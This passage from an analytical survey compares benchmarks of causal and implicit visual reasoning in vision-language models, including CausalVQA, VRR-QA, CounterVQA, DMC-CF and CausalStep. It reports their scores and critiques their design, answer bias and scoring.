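| Facts in the image contradict each other | 272 | 75.36 | 25.36 | 50 |
| The task is impossible or dangerous | 158 | 78.48 | 41.77 | 37 |
| All | 654 | 83.48 | 31.49 | 52 |

The two versions differ in format as well as in what the model knows, since a guesser gets half of the yes/no questions right and almost none of the free replies. If o3 knew some of the yes/no answers and guessed the rest, it would have to know about 67% of them to score 83.48%. The fall from 67% to 31% is still large. Another weakness of the yes/no questions is that the correct answer seems to be the same throughout a category, since every item contains the problem that its category names. The answer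 would always be no for missing objects, for example, and always yes for contradictions. This makes the scores misleading for a model that leans towards one answer. Qwen2.5-VL got 96.47% on missing objects and 3.30% on contradictions, as a model that nearly always said no would. But o3 scored at least 75% in every category, so its result can't come from such a bias.

This is strong evidence that o3 could often see a problem that it didn't mention. It is weaker evidence about causal reasoning, because a missing object or an ambiguous word has nothing to do with causes. Only the last category, impossible or dangerous tasks, depends on what would happen if someone carried out the instruction. In that category, o3 had its best score without a hint and its smallest drop.

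In some of the failures, the model identified the problem but did not report it. When Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning identified the problem in 40.9% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 17.7%. When they required the model to ask a clarifying question first, 94.62% of o3's questions and 96.32% of GPT-4o's were relevant to the hidden problem, though the requirement itself hints that something is unclear. When o3 could choose between asking and answering, it asked in 13.76% of cases, and its overall score barely changed from 31.49%. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may point out such problems more often.

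Huang and colleagues similarly argue that, on questions like the one with the badge and the coin, models can recognise useful evidence but lack the "agency" to look for it. Their benchmark, V-IRD, covers lengths, weights, temperatures, electrical circuits and the setting of a photo. The commercial models recognised all the reference objects and knew 96% of the relevant facts about them. Yet GPT-5.2 averaged 47.5% across the ten tasks, compared with 66.2% for people. Numerical answers counted as right if they were within 5% of the true value. On lengths, GPT-5.2 got 14.3% and people got 40.0%.

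To find out why, the researchers read the reasoning that six models wrote for ten cluttered images. On average, the model never mentioned the crucial clue in about 76% of failures, mentioned it without using it in 14%, and got the calculation wrong in 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the six, failed on five images, so each of its failures counts for 20 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues then gave the models hints on the same ten images, from naming the reference object up to stating its measurements. If the models' only problem were not knowing where to look, the hints should have helped all of them. Medium-sized models improved, but the largest ones stayed level or got worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the hints conflicted with what the large models had already learned about the objects. Measuring things in a photo may also be difficult even with the right reference object, as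 people's score of 40% on lengths suggests. Ten images are too few to decide between these explanations, but the result weakens the claim that agency is the main problem.

### On film clips, the causal questions are among the easiest

The most direct evidence that implicit causal questions are not especially hard comes from ImplicitQA, later VRR-QA. All of its questions are meant to be implicit, but only one of its nine categories is causal, covering characters' motives and likely future events. Alavi (2026), in *Perception First*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 questions from each category while preparing an entry for a competition based on the benchmark. The model got 95% of the causal and motivational questions right and 60% of those on depth, viewpoint and counting. The table adds the scores of people and o3 from Swetha and colleagues' original tests, with all scores in percent.

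| Category | Share of questions | People | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 2.9 | 100.0 | 86.2 | 100 |
| Causal and motivational | 8.2 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 95 |
| Physical context | 5.3 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 80 |
| Vertical position | 22.0 | 79.1 | 72.2 | 80 |
| Motion | 9.1 | 91.9 | 71.4 | 65 |
| Lateral position | 16.1 | 85.4 | 50.3 | 65 |
| Viewpoint and visibility | 4.1 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 60 |
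| Depth and proximity | 26.6 | 80.4 | 55.3 | 60 |
| Counting | 5.8 | 65.9 | 39.5 | 60 |

Gemini answered only 20 questions per category, so 95% means 19 right answers, but the pattern doesn't depend on any single score. Gemini got 39 of the 40 social and causal questions right and 36 of the 60 on depth, viewpoint and counting. o3, with many more questions, also did far better on causal questions than on depth or counting, and so did people. The exception is viewpoint, where o3 got 78.0%, so Gemini's 60% there may be partly bad luck.

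Models could do well on the causal questions without good causal reasoning. Swetha and colleagues removed the soundtracks, but Gemini received the clips with sound, and dialogue often reveals why a character does something. Sound can't be the whole explanation, because o3 got 85.4% from 16 silent frames. A model might also guess a likely motive from the wording of the options. A blind baseline for each category would show how much that helps.

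Alavi concludes that the benchmark is "perception-bound rather than reasoning-bound", meaning that models fail because they misread the picture. He read Gemini's reasoning on its 47 errors and found that the logic was almost always valid but started from a false observation, such as misjudging which object was closer to the camera. Extra reasoning steps lowered the score in two experiments. In one, a model described the clip without seeing the question, then answered from the description. Its score on 400 questions fell to 29.8%, about what guessing gives, because the description left out details needed to answer. In the other, Gemini got step-by-step instructions for judging depth, and its score on the competition's 172 test questions fell from 81.2% to 75.4%.

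This evidence supports the claim that misreading the picture is part of the problem better than it supports Alavi's stronger claim that it is the whole problem. If it were the whole problem, a clearer picture should help. Raising the video resolution for Gemini moved its score from 73.9% to 76.7%, a difference well within chance, and doubling the frame rate slightly lowered it. Alavi infers that the model had reached the limit of its perception, which is possible, but the result would be the same if perception were only part of the problem. Reasoning prompts also helped weaker models. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 39.0% to 56.1% on viewpoint questions when Swetha and colleagues told it to work through the spatial layout and the story first.

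Other entries to the competition scored well above the level at which Alavi found no way to improve further. The system in *Adaptive Dense Evidence Refinement for Video Relational Reasoning for VRR-QA Challenge* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.07% by examining more frames for questions on which a model's answers were unstable. *Question-Aware Evidence Ledgers for Video Relational Reasoning* (Ou, Qi and Ma, 2026) describes a system that reached 92.95% with GPT-5.5. It writes down what a question refers to, such as the things to count or the point of view to adopt, and changes an answer only if separate evidence clearly supports another option. It also uses tools that detect objects and estimate depth.

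A careful procedure can therefore accompany high scores on this benchmark, but GPT-5.5 may simply have better visual perception than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the tools help with perception as well as method. These scores are above the 83.0% that people got, but people answered a different set of questions. Alavi found that the same system scored about five to eight points higher on the competition's test questions than on the public ones.

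Spatial questions can be implicit without being causal. To say which of two characters is closer to a door that appears only in an earlier shot, a viewer has to remember the door, work out where the camera has moved and combine the two. Whether one calls that perception or spatial reasoning, the missing fact follows from geometry, not from a cause. About 69% of the benchmark's questions are spatial and 8% are causal, so a model could get every causal question wrong and still score 92%. The overall score, whether high or low, therefore gives very little evidence about causal reasoning.

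The film clips show that a question isn't hard just because its answer is off screen and depends on a cause. Because the benchmark has only implicit questions, it can't show whether they are as easy as explicit ones. It also covers a narrow kind of cause. Explaining why a character ran away takes a rough idea of what happened and ordinary knowledge of how people behave, while deciding whether ball B is heavier than ball A, or whether two objects would collide if a third were missing, requires judging speeds and positions accurately.

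Gemini 3.1 Pro got 19 of the 20 causal and motivational questions about films right, but only 25.37% of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions. Part of that difference comes from CLEVRER's per-question scoring, under which random answers get about 10%, compared with about 30% on the film questions. The rest is probably because CLEVRER requires a viewer to read the clip more precisely before reasoning about causes.

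## How is causal reasoning tested on real-world video?

Nobody can rerun a filmed scene, so people have to supply the right answers to causal questions about real footage. For NExT-QA, one of the first causal reasoning benchmarks to use real video, annotators wrote the questions and answers by hand. CausalVQA, which Meta released in June 2025, also checks that most people who watch the clip choose the same answer.

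### Early benchmarks and their critics

The NExT-QA benchmark appeared in 2021. According to *TraveLER* (2024), it has 5,440 videos averaging 44 seconds, and each question has five options that are often about equally plausible. *ATM* (2023) reports 47,700 questions. About 48% are causal, meaning they ask why someone did something or how something came about. *Large Language Models are Temporal and Causal Reasoners for Video Question Answering* (2023) gives the example "Why did the shortest girl cover her mouth near the end of the video?" Another 29% are about the order of actions, such as what one man did before another cut a ribbon.

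Later benchmarks went beyond "why" and "how" questions. ACQUIRED (2023) has counterfactual questions about real-life videos, and SUTD-TrafficQA (2021) covers road traffic. *EgoSPARK* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classifies the questions in Causal-VidQA (2022) as explanatory, counterfactual and predictive.

In *CausalVQA*, Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks like NExT-QA mostly ask about goals and mental states and include few counterfactual questions. The question about the girl fits this description, since its answer depends on what she felt or wanted and hardly at all on physics. They also argue that ACQUIRED and Causal-VidQA do little to ensure that a model needs the video to answer. Their comparison table rates benchmarks out of three in each column. NExT-QA gets one for physical causal reasoning and one for preventing shortcuts, SUTD-TrafficQA gets two for each,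 and ACQUIRED gets two and one. They give their own benchmark three in every column, including diversity, although all its footage comes from one collection.

There is stronger evidence than these ratings for the complaint that models can answer questions without the video. Foss and colleagues told their annotators to write questions that depend on the video, but a text-only model could still answer about 39% of them. A benchmark without this requirement probably has a similar problem. *Commonsense Video Question Answering through Video Grounded Entailment Tree Reasoning* (2025) describes a procedure that uses a language model to rework the answer options of existing benchmarks so that models cannot rely on spurious correlations. Reworking the options does not remove the risk that models have trained on an older benchmark. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) notes that models released after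 2021 may have had NExT-QA in their training data.

### CausalVQA's five types of question

CausalVQA has 793 questions, each in two versions. Foss and colleagues published labelled examples of three of the five question types. The other two are planning and descriptive. For planning, the table uses a question from their instructions that fits the definition, and for descriptive, it uses an invented question.

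| Type | What it asks | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the clip shows | 288 | What did the person pick up first? |
| Anticipation | What is likely to happen next | 208 | In which direction will the person move next? |
| Planning | The steps towards a goal, or why someone takes a step | 141 | Why does the person extend their left foot? |
| Counterfactual | What could have happened if something in the clip had been different | 89 | Is another ball available if the player loses this one? |
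| Hypothetical | What else could happen in the same situation | 67 | Is there enough of the drink's ingredient left for another serving? |

Anticipation questions are the same as CLEVRER's predictive ones. Foss and colleagues group every type except the descriptive one as "reasoning" questions.

Some of these questions need less causal reasoning than their labels suggest. The ball question requires spotting a second ball on the court, and because that ball is on screen, it is an explicit visual question under the sorting test in the previous section. The drink question requires working out which drink the person is making and how much of the ingredient is left. Three examples can't show how often labels overstate the causal reasoning needed. Planning questions can also be about a person's reasons, which is close to the focus on goals that Foss and colleagues criticise in other benchmarks.

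### From 3,764 questions to 793

The designers produced the questions in eight steps:

1. They picked 298 first-person videos, about 12 hours in all, from EgoExo4D, a collection that shows people playing sports, cooking and repairing bicycles. They left out activities with few physical interactions, such as solo dancing.
2. Sixteen annotators wrote 3,764 questions with answers and marked the stretch of video that each one needs. They worked without templates.
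3. A vision-language model watched each stretch and wrote wrong options, which a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then improved. In one clip the right answer was that the person would turn right, and one of the original wrong options was that the person would turn right and then left. Llama replaced it with a turn to the left to avoid an opponent.
4. Llama reworded the questions and replaced words that gave away the answer with neutral ones. This may be why the question about the drink says "beverage ingredient".
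5. Llama paraphrased the wrong options, and the designers shuffled the order of all five to make a second version of each question. The question and the right answer stayed the same.
6. Llama tried to answer both versions without the video. If it got both right, the designers dropped the question. This removed about 39%.
7. Human reviewers looked for problems such as a wrong answer, a badly chosen stretch of video, or a question that viewers could answer without watching. The designers removed another 53% at this stage.
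8. A group of 273 people with no earlier involvement answered what was left, with 15 people for each version. The designers removed the 14% of items for which the most common answer was not the official one.

The designers kept about one question in four. They set aside 100 easy ones for practice, which left 793 pairs, or 1,586 items. The clips average 25 seconds.

The right answer to a counterfactual question is the one people choose most often, whereas in CLEVRER a physics program determines it. Difficulty also depends on agreement. A pair is easy if more than 86.67% of people chose the right answer, medium if 70% to 86.67% did, and hard if fewer did. Agreement on a hard pair can be as low as 36.67%, so some answers count as right only because they were the most popular.

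The test excludes questions that most people got wrong and questions that Llama could answer from the text. Both rules widen the gap between human and model scores, although there is a good reason for the second.

### What paired accuracy measures

CausalVQA's main score is paired accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers both versions of it correctly. A model that guesses at random among five options gets a given version right 20% of the time and both right 4% of the time. A model that ignores the video but picks the same option in both versions can still score about 20%.

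Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the 2025 tests, got 71.63% of single items right and both versions right in 61.66% of pairs. Single-item accuracy is the share of pairs with both versions right plus half the share with only one right, so Gemini got exactly one version right in about 20% of pairs. If it had either known the answer or guessed at random, that share would have been about 11%. In the additional cases, it had probably narrowed down the options, and the new wording or order then changed its choice.

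The twin versions are a weaker test than they could be, because the correct answer is worded the same in both. A model that tends to choose that wording for reasons unrelated to the video will get both right. MVPBench, which Meta released on the same day, instead pairs similar videos that have opposite answers to the same question.

Foss and colleagues also use pairs to make a short test more precise. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, only the guesses add noise. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for one guess and 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 0.038 for a pair, so by this calculation 793 pairs can detect a difference between two models about as well as four times as many single questions. Gemini's results don't fit the know-or-guess assumption well, so the real gain is probably smaller.

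People's scores are not paired, because no one saw both versions of a question. The widely quoted comparison between 84.78% for people and 61.66% for Gemini therefore requires only the model to answer both versions correctly. On single items, the gap is 13 points instead of 23. A paired score for people would be below 84.78%. If their answers to the two versions were independent within each difficulty level, it would be about 74%, which is 12 points above Gemini's.

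### The scores of June 2025

Foss and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models with seven to eight billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs that models got right and the percentage of single items that people got right. The blind model is Qwen2.5-72B.

| Type | Blind model | Average of six models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People | People, last frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
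| Descriptive | 25.00 | 59.60 | 76.04 | 90.63 | 73.84 |
| Anticipation | 18.75 | 39.34 | 45.19 | 83.54 | 71.56 |
| Planning | 28.37 | 57.30 | 68.76 | 83.99 | 70.75 |
| Counterfactual | 34.83 | 46.83 | 49.45 | 76.57 | 69.19 |
| Hypothetical | 25.37 | 39.55 | 52.23 | 75.92 | 71.33 |
| All reasoning types | 25.15 | 45.70 | 53.46 | 81.43 | 70.89 |
| All questions | 25.09 | 50.76 | 61.66 | 84.78 | 71.83 |

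Gemini scored 23 points lower on reasoning questions than on descriptive ones, while people scored 9 points lower. In its 2025 announcement, *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning*, Meta concludes that models are getting better at questions about what happened but still struggle with questions about what could have happened or might happen next.

Part of Gemini's drop comes from the mix of questions. About 78% of the descriptive pairs are easy for people, compared with 45% of the reasoning pairs. Among easy pairs alone, Gemini still did worse on reasoning, getting 65% of those pairs right compared with 81% of the descriptive ones. Larger models did not always do better on reasoning questions. PerceptionLM and InternVL2.5, two of the small open models, scored 49.10% and 47.12% on them, ahead of GPT-4o's 43.16%, although GPT-4o was far better on descriptive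 questions.

Models trailed people most on anticipation. Gemini got 61 of the 110 easy anticipation pairs right, while people got 94% of the same questions right. The models saw less of each clip than people did. Gemini and GPT-4o received ten evenly spaced frames, about one every two and a half seconds in an average clip, and the open models received 16. Predicting which way someone is about to move requires seeing the last second or so. But people who saw only the last frame still got 71.56% of the anticipation items right, so a lack of frames is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

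The scores for counterfactual and hypothetical questions are too uncertain to tell which type is harder for models. There are only 67 hypothetical pairs, so a model's score on them has a margin of error of about 12 points. Gemini got 35 of those 67 pairs right and 44 of the 89 counterfactual ones.

Foss and colleagues also turned off Gemini's thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. This is a sizeable handicap on a reasoning test, so the 2025 scores understate what even Gemini 2.5 Flash could do.

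### How much of the test needs the video

The blind model got 25.09% of pairs right, just above the 20% it could get by sticking with a favourite option, and every model with video scored far higher. The blind score isn't lower partly because the designers filtered the questions with Llama but ran the blind test with Qwen, which has different knowledge. Reviewers also edited some questions after the filtering and may have reintroduced hints.

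Counterfactual questions have the highest blind score, 34.83%, and the smallest gain from video. The six models that saw the clips averaged only 12 points more. The wording of a counterfactual question can suggest its answer, as with the question about the cup and the missing ball.

The last-frame test measures how much answers depend on watching events unfold. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, got 21.69% of pairs right from the last frame and 49.05% from 16 frames. The extra frames added 40 points on descriptive questions but only 20 on reasoning questions. People went from 71.83% to 84.78%, so most of what they needed was already in one frame. Foss and colleagues think this is because everyday activity is regular, and the final moment of a clip often predicts the next one regardless of what came before.

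On hard pairs, people scored about 62% from the last frame and 60% from the whole clip. The lack of improvement is partly a side effect of selection, since the answers of people who saw the whole clip decided which pairs counted as hard. Still, the whole clip should have helped if these pairs required careful attention to causes over time. Many of them are probably hard because they are ambiguous.

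CausalVQA also covers a narrow range of activities. About 60% of its questions are about basketball, rock climbing or soccer, and most of the rest are about cooking or bicycle repair. All of these activities have a clear goal, which makes them easier to predict than much of ordinary life.

### What newer models do on first-person video

The CausalVQA scores above date from June 2025, and every model tested is now several generations old. Meta keeps the correct answers private, so developers can get a score only by submitting their model's answers to Meta's leaderboard. The leaderboard also covers MVPBench and IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones. Reports on the flagship models of late 2026 don't appear to include CausalVQA scores.

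The newer benchmark *SCP* (2026), with 2,500 questions on predicting spatial outcomes in 1,181 videos, found substantial gaps between people and 23 recent models. EgoSPARK, from November 2026, is closer to CausalVQA because it also uses first-person video and covers all of CausalVQA's reasoning types. Kim and colleagues took EgoSPARK's test questions from four existing datasets and filtered them more strictly than Foss and colleagues did for CausalVQA. They removed questions that GPT-5.4-mini could answer from the text in all three attempts, then questions that another model could answer with the key moments blacked out. This left 3,901 of 6,028 questions, and annotators checked the evidence for 1,639 of them.

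Models answer in their own words, and another language model judges the answers. On the 1,639 checked questions, GPT-6.1 Sol got 33.0% right, Gemini 3.8 Flash 26.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.5%. These scores aren't comparable to CausalVQA's, because models here have no options to choose from. A question about what someone will do next may also have several reasonable answers, and the judge could mark some of them wrong. The main results don't include a human score, which would show how much this affects the scores.

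EgoSPARK also requires models to give evidence for their answers: when the key events happen, which hands, tools and objects take part, and how the events depend on each other. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right answer and roughly the right times on 12.0% of questions. It also named the right participants on 6.8%, and got the dependencies right as well on 2.7%. Only about one in twelve of its correct answers came with fully correct evidence. A model could use the right evidence and still report it badly, so these figures are a better measure of how far its account can be trusted than of how it reached the answer.

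To test whether models failed because they couldn't find the right moments, Kim and colleagues told two open models when the key events took place. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 24.8% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 21.8% to 25.4% for GLM-4.6V-Flash. Misleading times lowered accuracy to 16.8% and 20.0%, respectively. The models use timing information, but even with correct times they got about three quarters of the questions wrong.

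Across 12 systems, accuracy was highest on counterfactual questions (27.0%) and lowest on hypothetical questions (11.6%). One counterfactual question is what would happen if someone had not spread Nutella on a tortilla, and the expected answer is that the tortilla stays dry. A model can reach this answer by negating what the clip shows, much as it can answer many of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions from the collisions in the video. Hypothetical questions assume an action that nobody performed, so the clip gives a model less to negate.

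The evidence labels also suggest that causes in everyday footage differ from those in simulated collisions. Annotators found 19 pairs of events in which one caused the other and 348 in which one enabled the other, as when unfolding a tortilla lets the person cut it the way they do. Models tend to report such links between unrelated events. When Kim and colleagues gave GLM-4.6V-Flash the correct events, it linked 94% of the unrelated pairs that shared a tool or target object and 73% of the other unrelated pairs. For the reasoning model Cosmos-Reason2, the figures were 81% and 58%. CLEVRER's rule would also link events that share an object, but a cook can use the same knife for two unrelated jobs.

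## Can models follow interventions and long chains of causes in video?

Models usually lose accuracy when a question changes two things in a clip instead of one, and sometimes when an effect lies several steps from its cause. Longer chains give a model more chances to make a mistake, but none of the main benchmarks shows that the number of steps causes the drop, because questions with longer chains also tend to have different clips, different patterns of right answers or less reliable answer keys.

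A causal graph lets a designer choose how many causal steps a question tests. In the clip where ball A hits ball B and B knocks over the cup, asking whether B would have moved without A tests one arrow of the graph. Asking whether the cup would have fallen without A tests two. If someone in the clip is also humming, no arrow runs from the humming to the cup, so removing the humming should not affect the cup. For filmed video, people or language models have to write the graph.

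### Three levels of question from one graph

*CounterVQA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a different team than I-VQA, starts with 1,200 videos from Ego-Exo4D, which CausalVQA also uses. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, builds a graph of causes and effects for each video by playing four roles in turn. In the first, it rates how likely each pair of actions is to be cause and effect and keeps the top fifth. In the other three, it checks each remaining link, looks for flaws in that check, and decides whether to add the link to the graph.

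The graphs then determine which questions to ask.

| Level | What the question removes | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The step just before the target, with no arrow between them | Without pouring the milk, would the person still add hot water to the mug? | Yes |
| 2 | A step at least two arrows before the target | Without opening the drawer, would the person have put the cucumber in the bowl? | No: the bowl was in the drawer |
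| 3 | A plausible step that never happened | Without kneading dough, would the person still finish cooking the noodles? | Yes |

Chen and colleagues kept only videos whose graphs suited all three levels, for example those with a path of at least three arrows. A language model wrote 30 candidate questions for each of the remaining 712 videos. Two text-only models then tried to answer the questions from written captions, and the team kept the 3,987 that the models got right, roughly one in five.

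Some of these details come from the supplement to *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*, a CVPR 2026 Findings paper that presents the same work under a new title. The supplement calls the benchmark CounterVQA, describes the same training method, CFGPT, and reports identical scores.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
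| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.0 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.6 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after CFGPT | 70.1 | 71.6 | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Chen and colleagues say performance degrades significantly on multi-step chains, but their table doesn't show this. Three of the five untrained models scored up to two points lower on level 2 than on level 1, and the other two scored 13 and 7.5 points higher.

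The absolute scores are hard to interpret. The questions are about whether something would still happen, so random guessing should score about 50%, yet GPT-4o scored 6.2%. Probably the marking requires more than a correct yes or no, or many replies failed for some other reason, such as their format. The supplement reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could tell whether a step had happened for 98.2% of the questions, and concludes that its failures come from reasoning. That may be right, but the marking could also explain a score so far below chance.

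The right answer also depends heavily on the level, because the instructions for writing questions make it yes at level 1, no at level 2 and usually yes at level 3. If only the yes or no counted, a model that always said yes would get about 73% right. The model trained with CFGPT must not always say yes, since it scored 71.6% at level 2, where the answer is no. But training could teach a model to recognise a level from its wording, since level 3 questions ask about the video's overall goal while the others ask about a single step.

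Errors in the graphs affect level 2 most. When people checked a sample of the arrows, 88% were correct. If errors are independent, a path of two arrows is entirely correct 78% of the time, and a path of three 69%. The caption check should remove some bad questions, but it can't catch a mistake that the captions also suggest.

Even a correct path doesn't determine the answer. Someone who hadn't opened the drawer could have put the cucumber in another bowl. In one of the supplement's examples, the official answer is that a mechanic who hadn't adjusted the chain crank would not have adjusted the wheel, but the explanation given is only that the adjustment might have been less precise.

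### Two interventions at once

*DMC-CF* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about 1,614 real clips that average about nine seconds. Annotators described the causes in each clip and wrote 5,317 counterfactual questions by hand. A multimodal model then turned the annotations into causal graphs and used them to write about 10,000 more questions, some of which change two things at once.

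The graphs separate conditions, which a question may change, from general rules such as friction, which it may not. They also separate intermediate results from the final one. One of the prompts contains a small example, in which a block slides along a rough board and stops before the end:

- **Conditions:** the block starts off moving to the right, and the board is long enough.
- **Rule:** the rough board slows the block.
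- **Intermediate result:** the block slows down as it slides.
- **Final result:** the block stops on the board.

Suppose an annotator asks what would happen if the board were much shorter, and the answer is that the block would slide off the end. The new graph has a new intermediate result, that the block is still moving when it reaches the end. To add a second intervention, the model changes another condition that this result depends on, such as the block's starting speed, so that the result no longer holds. The same clip can then produce four questions.

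| Changes | Question | Answer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | If the board were much shorter, would the block slide off the end? | Yes | Imagining one change |
| One | If the block started off moving to the right, would it slide off the end? | No | Watching the clip, where this happened and the block stayed on |
| Two | If the board were much shorter and the block started more slowly, would it slide off the end? | No | Imagining two changes |
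| Two | If the board were much shorter and the block started off moving to the right, would it slide off the end? | Yes | Imagining one change and keeping one fact |

Only the third question really involves two interventions, and its answer key is the least certain because the answer depends on how much slower the block starts. Suppose the block starts at 2 m/s and friction slows it by 2 m/s every second. It needs 1 m to stop, so it slides off a board half a metre long. If it starts at 1 m/s, it stops after 25 cm and stays on. If it starts at 1.5 m/s, it needs 56 cm and still slides off.

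A simulator would compute the answer from the new speed. In DMC-CF, the answer is "no" because the model was told to choose a change that would make it "no". Zhang and colleagues had people rate 50 of these questions on how much they depended on the video (3.2 out of 5) and how well they kept to its content (4.1 out of 5), but neither rating covers whether "no" is correct.

### How answer bias distorts the scores

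Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.25% with one intervention to 63.33% with two, and GPT-5.2's fell from 75.19% to 55.20%. The results on yes/no questions are more complicated.

| Model | One change, yes | One change, no | Two changes, yes | Two changes, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.92 | 90.52 | 61.16 | 49.31 |
| Claude 4 | 72.61 | 85.02 | 69.94 | 46.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.31 | 88.18 | 73.68 | 53.10 |
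| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 84.44 | 80.18 | 71.02 | 39.03 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 42.75 | 92.35 | 28.52 | 68.12 |

Qwen3-VL Instruct has the best scores in both "no" columns and the worst in both "yes" columns. With two changes, it answered no to 68% of the questions whose correct answer was no and to 71% of those whose correct answer was yes, so its answers did not distinguish between the two. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it answers no whenever an assumption conflicts with the clip.

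GPT-5.2's 20-point fall from one change to two comes entirely from the "no" questions, where it went from 90.52% to 49.31%. It did slightly better on the "yes" questions with two changes. But a viewer can answer the "no" questions with one change by watching the clip, without reasoning about an intervention. The fall therefore reflects both the added difficulty of a second intervention and the loss of these easier questions.

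The design doesn't allow a comparison between one-change and two-change questions that have the same answer, because the answer is yes to every question with one real change and no to every question with two. A model that followed the first change and ignored the second would get all the one-change questions right and all the two-change questions wrong. Gemini's scores of 86% and 53% suggest that it sometimes does this, though wrong answer keys would have the same effect.

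Gemini also lost 13 points on the "yes" questions when the second assumption repeated something already true of the clip. The two sets cover different questions, which may explain part of the drop. Judging by the overall scores, fewer than half of the hand-written questions had a suitable place for a second change.

Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have written the two-change questions in the main results, since GPT-5.2 scored 55.20% there and 55.22% on a set that Zhang and colleagues label as Gemini's. On a set written by Qwen3-VL Thinking, Gemini's score fell from 62.07% to 56.14%, and its lead over Claude 4 shrank from three points to one. But GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 also did worse on Qwen's set, by five and four points, so Gemini's drop isn't clear evidence that it benefits from answering its own questions. Qwen didn't gain from answering its own questions.

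Gemini and Qwen received the video, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 received one frame every two seconds, or about five frames of an average clip.

### Answering one link at a time

A model that sees a whole video can sometimes use the end to answer a question about the middle. *CausalStep* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) prevents this by showing each video in causally linked segments. The benchmark has 100 videos, averaging about seven minutes each, and 1,852 multiple-choice questions. Each question has eight options, so random guessing scores 12.5% on average.

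The test runs in a fixed order:

1. The model sees the first segment and answers a descriptive question about it.
2. If it is right, it sees the next segment as well and answers a causal question about how the two are connected.
3. As long as it keeps answering correctly, it moves on to the next pair of segments, with its previous answer as context.
4. If it gets a causal question wrong, the chain breaks, and it starts a new one with the descriptive question for the same segment. If it gets a descriptive question wrong, it starts again at the next segment.

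| | Videos finished without an error | Longest chain per video (average) | Restarts per video | Descriptive accuracy | Causal accuracy from one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29% | 5.94 | 2.42 | 77.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 6.90 | 1.68 | 84.6% | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 51% | 7.19 | 1.69 | 85.2% | 39.8% |
| People | 79% | 8.03 | 0.74 | 92.0% | 76.8% |
| Perfect score | 100% | 8.76 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

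Li and colleagues read the gap between 51% and 79% as a weakness in sustaining long chains of reasoning. The restart counts suggest a simpler explanation, that causal questions within a chain are about as easy as descriptive ones. A video has 8.76 segments on average, and a model answers one question per segment plus one more after each failed causal question. With 1.69 restarts per video, o4-mini must have got roughly 16% to 19% of its questions wrong, close to its 15% error rate on descriptive questions. The same calculation for people gives about 8%, which matches their descriptive error rate.

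Small error rates add up over a long video, even if the model's reasoning doesn't get worse along the way. A model that gets 83% of questions right, with independent errors, would finish 57% of three-segment videos without a mistake, 19% of nine-segment videos and 2% of twenty-segment ones. The errors aren't fully independent, since o4-mini once got 30 links in a row right. Some videos must therefore be much easier than others. Measuring accuracy at each position in the chain would show whether later links are harder.

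The low scores in the last column come from a separate test, in which the model sees only the current segment when it answers a causal question, so half of the evidence is missing. People could usually infer the missing part, but models usually could not. The result was similar on I-VQA, whose designers had cut out the relevant footage.

The published totals don't quite fit the design. With 8.76 segments per video, there should be 876 descriptive questions and 776 causal ones, since the first segment of each video has no causal question. Li and colleagues report 1,852 questions, split equally between the two types.

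### Pointing to the evidence

A model can answer correctly without finding the events that make its answer right. *CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tests whether models can locate those events. In one clip, the question is why a woman stopped. The evidence is that a child bent down and the woman waited. The model has to give the time of each event and, for each second, draw a box around the person involved.

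The benchmark has 2,066 six-option questions about 1,015 short clips of busy scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the people and objects in the clips, human annotators corrected the descriptions, and the model then wrote questions with supporting evidence. To check that the evidence was needed, the designers blacked it out and discarded any question that a model could still answer. Only 40% of the questions passed this and the other checks.

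Zhang and colleagues score the evidence by overlap, which is the part the model's answer and the true answer share, divided by everything that either covers. They multiply the overlap in time by the overlap of the boxes. If the true event runs from second 2 to second 6 and the model says 4 to 8, the overlap in time is 2/6. If the boxes overlap by 0.3, the score is 0.1, which is the pass mark. They average the score over all the people and objects in the evidence, so missing one of two would halve it to 0.05, which fails.

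| Model | Right answers | Right, evidence located | Right, no evidence located | Right when given the true evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.34% | 7.60% | 42.26% | 75.61% |
| GPT-5 | 46.32% | 12.68% | 32.91% | 71.88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.09% | 0.29% | 40.80% | 59.68% |

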